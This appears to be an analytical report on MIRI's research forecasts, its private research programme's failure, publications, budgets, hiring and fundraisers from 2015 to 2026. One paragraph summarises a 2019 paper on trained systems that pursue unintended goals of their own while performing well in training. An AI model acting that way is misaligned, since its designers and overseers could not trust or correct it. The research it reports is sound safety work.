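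In the table, the first number is the prediction and the second is MIRI's grade for the result. The figures up to 2017 come from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), and the 2018 figures come from the review in which MIRI graded that year.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 1 |
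| Robust delegation | 3 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| – Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | |
| – Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | |
| – Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | |
| Subsystem alignment | | | | 2 → 2 |
| Other | | | | 2 → 2 |

In its review of 2017, MIRI listed the 2016 prediction for embedded world-models as 3. This looks like a mistake, since Soares had written in August 2016 that he expected "sizable" progress.

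In the three broad areas, MIRI did at least as well as it predicted in every year up to 2017. The older categories show three shortfalls, two in error tolerance and one in value specification. These shortfalls don't appear in the broad areas because robust delegation always receives the highest grade given to any of its three parts. MIRI warned that the new categories made its 2016 predictions look more accurate than they had been. In the older categories, 8 of its 15 predictions for 2015–2017 were exactly right.

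The grades help identify what surprised MIRI. In 2016, for example, it made good progress on a problem it had planned to neglect, and little on the two it had prioritized. But an outsider cannot judge from the grades how much the progress was worth. MIRI gave itself the top grade for logical uncertainty in both 2015 and 2016, but four of the five results that Open Philanthropy's reviewers found mostly unimpressive were on that subject.

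The predictions also vary in value as forecasts. Soares published those for 2015 and 2016 only in August 2016, when he already knew how 2015 had turned out. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), he published that year's predictions early in the year for the first time. MIRI also explained there that each grade depended on the largest single result, so ten modest results earned no higher a grade than one modest result.

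The predictions and grades covered only public work. In 2018 MIRI kept more of its research private than Garrabrant had expected, which helps explain why three of the five grades were lower than he had predicted and none were higher. MIRI said the grades were not a good guide to its overall progress. It then stopped making such predictions because it could not tell how much it would publish in 2019.

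### The 2017 research directions

MIRI announced the private work in the same 2017 strategy post. Its senior staff now thought human-level AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, and they wanted to explore some new, very preliminary ideas. They planned to keep this work private until at least late 2017 and then decide whether to publish any of it. Instead, by November 2018 MIRI had made most of its research private by default.

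Soares described the new directions, without technical details, in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018). Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a very large number of internal settings little by little to reduce errors. The resulting systems often work well, but people find it hard to see how. MIRI hoped to find a different foundation for AI that people could understand and direct from the start. Its researchers also looked for parts of thinking that they could make transparent, and built software to test their ideas on difficult alignment problems. Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

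He warned that most outsiders would see no practical use in the research, but wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

Under the new "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, MIRI would keep a result private unless it explicitly decided to release it. Soares argued that MIRI was in a hurry, that explaining half-formed ideas took time, and that few outsiders would benefit from them. He also worried that work on alignment might help others build more powerful AI. Some ideas would be harmless, like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but does not make computers faster. Others might be more like probability theory, which cannot sort photographs by itself but helped people invent systems that can. Soares did not think he could tell in advance which kind an idea would be.

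He added that MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and that they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He also noted that solitary or isolated people had often done the early work in a science, and that many startup founders had found secrecy helped them focus. He listed several drawbacks of the policy, including weaker recruitment, less scientific feedback and more difficulty raising money, and expected MIRI to face most of them in full.

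In May 2019 MIRI called its progress on the new directions "steady and significant", but significantly slower than it would have liked. Its December fundraiser post included a more cautious report from Soares, who said that progress had been "slower than expected" and that he had spent a disappointing amount of time clearing up his own confusions. He still felt that he understood more each week, and he expected exciting results on central alignment problems "reasonably soon".

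A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether it had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. He did not blame the pandemic, and many of MIRI's researchers had found they worked better after leaving Berkeley for quieter places.

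The cause matters because another group might succeed with a sound idea that MIRI had carried out badly, but nobody should repeat the attempt if the theory was wrong. Outsiders could not investigate the cause because MIRI had not published the details. If it had, they might also have found any flaw in the theory earlier.

Some staff left, others tried to rescue parts of the project, and the rest looked for something new. MIRI had told donors that the research was speculative, so it did not break a promise when the project failed. But Soares's December 2019 forecast was badly wrong, and donors had no independent way to check it when they gave.

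### The public work and a missing paper

MIRI's public research continued alongside the private projects. In "Embedded Agency" (2018), Garrabrant and Abram Demski presented the problems of agent foundations as aspects of one larger question: how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Many earlier theories treat the agent as standing outside its environment.

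"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) was closer to the machine-learning systems most AI researchers were building. Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three collaborators from outside MIRI asked what happens when training produces a system that pursues goals of its own. Such a system might do well in training while pursuing a goal its designers never intended. MIRI was very pleased with the discussion and further research the paper prompted in the wider field.

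In its 2018 fundraiser post, MIRI (2018) announced a forthcoming paper under the title "The Inner Alignment Problem". By May 2019 the paper was coming out in instalments. The post also listed a forthcoming paper by Soares on tiling agents. These agents build successors that share their goals, and those successors build others, like a pattern of repeating tiles. An agent that relies on formal proof cannot in general prove that its own methods of proof are reliable, so it has trouble justifying trust in a successor that uses the same methods.

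Soares said that he had solved the original version of this problem, and that the paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". MIRI still called it forthcoming in May 2019. The paper was not among the major publications MIRI listed that December or the write-ups it listed for 2020, when it instead highlighted work by Garrabrant and research associate Vanessa Kosoy. Two years after the announcement, donors still had no evidence of the solution beyond Soares's statement.

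Unpublished work also caused problems for people who advised donors. *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity* (2016) evaluated papers by what they added to the field and whether someone else would probably have written them anyway, which outsiders cannot do for research that an organisation keeps private.

In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and their costs. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that fear of speeding up AI was not the main reason there was no complete list, and that MIRI wanted donors who would pay for varied experiments without a detailed justification of each one. Sabien considered the agent foundations research a clear success. Sabien also thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it had produced "(essentially) nothing". This push may have been a different project from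 the 2017 directions, since its dates are later.

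## Spending, hiring and the years without a fundraiser

Donors could see little of MIRI's research after 2018, but they could compare its spending and hiring with its plans. MIRI kept close to its budgets for 2016 and 2017. In 2018 it spent about a third more than it had forecast, and in 2019 about a quarter more. It nearly met its 2017 hiring goal. In 2020 it turned away from the research it had been hiring for. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 let it go without a formal fundraiser until December 2025.

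### Forecasts and actual spending

MIRI made each forecast in the table before the year it covered began. The tax figures come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a public collection of MIRI's returns.

| Year | Forecast | Date of forecast | MIRI's own later figure | Tax return | Tax return against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.825m | Dec 2015 | $1.73m | $1.76m | 3% under |
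| 2017 | $2–2.2m | Sept 2016 | Just under $2.1m | $2.12m | Within range |
| 2018 | $2.8m | Dec 2017 | Just over $3.75m | $3.66m | 31% over |
| 2019 | $3.5m | Dec 2017 | About $6m | $6.05m | 73% over |
| 2019 | $4.8m (range $4.4–5.5m) | Nov 2018 | About $6m | $6.05m | 26% over |
| 2020 | $6.8m (range $6.4–7.4m) | Dec 2019 | Slightly above $7.4m | $7.72m | 13% over |
| 2021 | $6–7.5m | Dec 2020 | Not published | $6.81m | Within range |

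MIRI's figures and its tax returns agree closely, so accounting differences cannot explain the large overshoots.

In 2016 MIRI came in under budget because it hired fewer researchers than planned. In 2017 it spent just under $2.1 million, the middle of its original forecast range. Both revisions to that forecast were less accurate. In April it raised the forecast to a point estimate of $2.25 million, and by December, after several researchers had left, it had cut the estimate to $1.9 million.

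### What the 2017 windfall paid for

MIRI began spending more than planned after its 2017 fundraiser, which was unexpectedly large. Its revenue that year exceeded its spending by $3.8 million. In 2018 it spent about $950,000 more than Bourgon had forecast, and it explained where much of the extra money had gone.

The largest item with a published cost was about $300,000 for a new office in Berkeley. The space that suited MIRI best was available from 1 November 2018, two months before MIRI could move in, and its open layout needed rebuilding. Bourgon thought MIRI would almost certainly have ended up somewhere much worse on the original budget.

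MIRI spent about another $170,000 on nine research interns, who each stayed for about two and a half months. It offered them higher wages than before because engineers had well-paid alternatives. It also spent $54,000 on grants for two people retraining to work on AI alignment, using money Open Philanthropy had given specifically for this rather than the windfall.

These items leave roughly $430,000 of the overshoot to explain. Much of this went on workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which introduced programmers to AI risk at MIRI's expense and helped it find recruits. MIRI held the first in February 2018 and seven more that year. It also spent more than expected on legal fees for staff visas, and raised the salaries of some employees who had been earning well below market rates.

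Bourgon concluded in November 2018 that MIRI could use unexpected money to do very valuable work, though he could not promise it would do so again. The early results were modest, with one workshop participant working at MIRI full-time, four who had become interns, and about ten more with good prospects of joining. The recruits' value also depended on the research they joined, and the main project largely failed.

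In 2019 MIRI spent about $6 million, well above the top of Bourgon's range. It said only that this matched the higher end of estimates it had revised internally early that year. According to the tax returns, salaries accounted for just over half of the $2.4 million increase in spending from 2018. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer whom MIRI hired in late 2018, earned $428,513 in 2019, nearly three times as much as Yudkowsky. Bourgon had named Kmett as an example of the senior people MIRI could now afford.

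MIRI spent more in 2019 than Bourgon had forecast in December 2017, mainly because he underestimated the cost of a larger organisation. His figure of $3.5 million assumed that MIRI would hire about ten researchers, and it hired eight, so fast hiring does not explain the overshoot. Judging by its later staff numbers, MIRI had about 11 researchers when he made the forecast, so he was budgeting for a team of about 21, or roughly $170,000 of total spending per researcher. MIRI finished 2019 with about 19 researchers, having spent more than $310,000 for each. Both averages include rent, administration and workshops.

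MIRI could afford the error. In 2018 its revenue still exceeded its spending by $2 million, and in 2019 it spent $1.3 million more than it received. But it had relaxed its standard of 18 months of runway, and in 2019 Bourgon described 15 to 18 months as "exactly where we want to be".

MIRI attributed most of the 2020 overshoot to a different cause, the pandemic. It had paid to move staff out of Berkeley and to take other precautions.

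### Hiring goals

In September 2016 MIRI had seven technical researchers and two more about to join. It planned to grow to between 13 and 17, at a cost of $3–4 million a year, and then probably stop growing. Bourgon dropped this limit in December 2017. The new research directions needed software engineers, who were easier to find than mathematicians able to work with little supervision. MIRI set out to hire around ten research staff in two years.

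MIRI hired slowly at first, adding two researchers by late November 2018 and a third by the end of the year. It hired faster in 2019, and by December it had added eight, with a ninth due to start in February 2020. That was two short of its goal, or one short counting the ninth, but at the top of the range of six to eight that Bourgon had thought most likely in May.

MIRI was better at predicting how many people it would hire than how much it would spend, although Bourgon's model had treated hiring as the main uncertainty.

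In the 2019 fundraiser post, Bourgon wrote that MIRI expected to add around ten more researchers by the end of 2021. He told donors that raising $1 million would put MIRI in a great position to keep growing. MIRI changed course a year later. The team was largest in 2020, according to MIRI (2025), so the expected growth did not happen. Pay for staff other than officers fell from $3.7 million in 2020 to $3.0 million in 2022.

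Donors who gave in 2019 to help MIRI expand had some reason to be disappointed, but hiring ten more people for a project its leaders had lost confidence in would have been a worse use of their money.

### Why MIRI stopped holding fundraisers

In April 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million over two years, the largest grant MIRI had received until then. Together with what remained of an earlier grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) put at roughly 60% of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had planned to draw $1.46 million of the new grant from a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. It then abandoned the partnership, but other funders supplied the money, according to an update to MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

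MIRI still planned to hold a fundraiser that winter, but its *November 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that, "contrary to my previous announcement", there would be no formal drive. The following month, Bourgon explained that MIRI had already received about $6.4 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. He added that its research was in transition, and that it would "wait to make our case to donors when our plans are more solid".

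MIRI could afford to wait because Open Philanthropy's grants would cover $4.38 million of the $6–7.5 million that Bourgon expected to spend in 2021, and MIRI ended 2020 with net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $9.6 million. Its uncertain plans were probably the more important reason for waiting, since it had held a fundraiser in 2018 despite having about a year and a half of reserves.

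Two gifts in 2021 then removed the need for a fundraiser for several years. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced both in May. The anonymous investor who had made the large Ethereum gift in May 2017 donated the cryptocurrency MKR, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. Buterin gave Ethereum worth $4,378,159. Together they came to almost $20 million, nearly three times what MIRI had raised in all ten fundraisers combined.

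The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million of the gift a year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available from 2025. The limit made the money last and prevented MIRI from using the whole gift for a sudden expansion. In November 2021 MIRI again told supporters it would hold no formal fundraiser, though it took part in Giving Tuesday and other matching schemes.

The tax returns show how long the money lasted:

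| Year | Donations and grants | Spending | Net assets at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.55m | $6.05m | $8.62m |
| 2020 | $7.63m | $7.72m | $9.56m |
| 2021 | $25.77m | $6.81m | $29.61m |
| 2022 | $1.60m | $5.33m | $23.76m |
| 2023 | $1.20m | $6.88m | $19.66m |
| 2024 | $0.60m | $6.51m | $15.24m |

MIRI's smaller research programme helped too, since spending in 2022 was about 30% lower than in 2020. But donations fell much further. In all of 2024, MIRI received slightly less than it raised in the 2019 drive alone. Nobody can tell how much of this decline came from not asking for donations, because Open Philanthropy's large grants had also ended and some donors may have seen that MIRI had plenty of money.

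### New priorities and the December 2024 update

MIRI changed its purpose during the pause. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, was moving far too slowly to prevent a catastrophe. They also thought the release of ChatGPT had made governments and the public more willing to discuss the risk of extinction. In 2023 MIRI adopted three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, communication with a broad audience, and continued research. It expected policy and communications to take priority over research. Bourgon became chief executive that June, after a trial period that began in February.

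Most of MIRI's past donors had given to support technical research, and MIRI did not know how many of them would fund the new work. Several readers of its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the change. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

In a December 2024 status update, MIRI said it had planned a formal fundraiser for that year but decided against one because it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It still welcomed donations, partly as a sign of how much support its new strategy might attract. When a reader complained that the update gave barely any details of the year's work, a member of MIRI's communications team agreed and said donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal the next year.

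MIRI said it had more money than expected because its investments had done well and its spending, projected at $5.6 million for 2024, had been lower than planned. The second reason now looks doubtful. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, reports expenses of $6,508,701, which is 16% above a projection MIRI made with less than a month of the year left.

MIRI's estimates from late in 2017, 2018 and 2020 were also too low, though by smaller amounts. MIRI has not explained the 2024 difference, and some of it may come from accounting. Skipping the fundraiser was still consistent with MIRI's policy of keeping two years of reserves, because the $15.2 million in net assets on its tax return would have covered more than two years at the $6.5–7 million it expected to spend in 2025.

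### The 2025 drive and the gifts of 2026

In December 2025, MIRI expected its spending for the year to total about $7.1 million, slightly more than it had forecast. Much of its communications work concerned Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller but cost MIRI far more than it earned. MIRI wanted to hire more communications and policy staff, and its middle estimate for 2026 spending was $8 million.

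It set its fundraising target by working out how much it needed for two years and subtracting the reserves it expected to have left:

2 × $8 million − $10 million = $6 million

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match the first $1.6 million, so MIRI needed $4.4 million from other donors. MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million but did not publish a calculation for it. The same formula gives that figure if annual spending rises to $10 million, near the top of MIRI's projections.

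The size of the target depended heavily on the two-year rule. MIRI would have needed to raise only $2 million for the eighteen months of runway that Bourgon had wanted in 2017, and nothing for the twelve months it had aimed for in 2015. A longer runway made it easier to offer secure jobs and plan long projects, but a donor could reasonably have asked whether MIRI needed the money as urgently as other charities did.

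MIRI raised $1,802,437 from donors and received the full $1.6 million in matching money, for a total of $3,402,437, or 57% of its target. More than two thirds of the donors' money arrived on or after 25 December, including $582,427 on the last day. MIRI thought donors had come together to secure the whole match. This is plausible, because the fund would match only what others gave, and MIRI's first count in January was just over $1.6 million. But the late giving is weak evidence that matching had an effect, since nearly half of the money in the 2016 drive also came in its last week.

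MIRI called its 2025 fundraiser its largest ever, which is true only if the total includes matching money. The 2017 drive raised $2.5 million, or about $2.2 million without the poker players' match. That is roughly $400,000 more than donors gave in 2025. The 2017 drive also covered more than a year of MIRI's spending, while the 2025 drive covered less than half a year.

About 350 people and organisations gave in 2025, almost the same number as in 2017 and 2018, despite the book's publicity. Of these, 195 were new donors, who provided 38% of the money. MIRI's new strategy had therefore attracted new supporters, but many earlier donors no longer gave. MIRI also noted that cryptocurrency prices had been falling, which may have reduced gifts from cryptocurrency holders, who had given generously in earlier booms.

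MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising the rest of its target. Instead, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January to complete it, and soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million. The drive and the two later gifts brought in $16.3 million, about a fifth of it from the drive. MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled. It had expected to hold $10 million at the end of 2025, and adding the new money gives about $26.3 million, or 2.6 times as much.

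MIRI did not announce another fundraiser in its latest updates, from early November 2026. It may have been too early for one, since the 2025 fundraiser took place in December. But if MIRI spends $8 million in 2026, it will have about $18 million left, more than the $16 million it needs for two years at that rate. It would fall short of its two-year rule only if spending grew well beyond the middle estimate.
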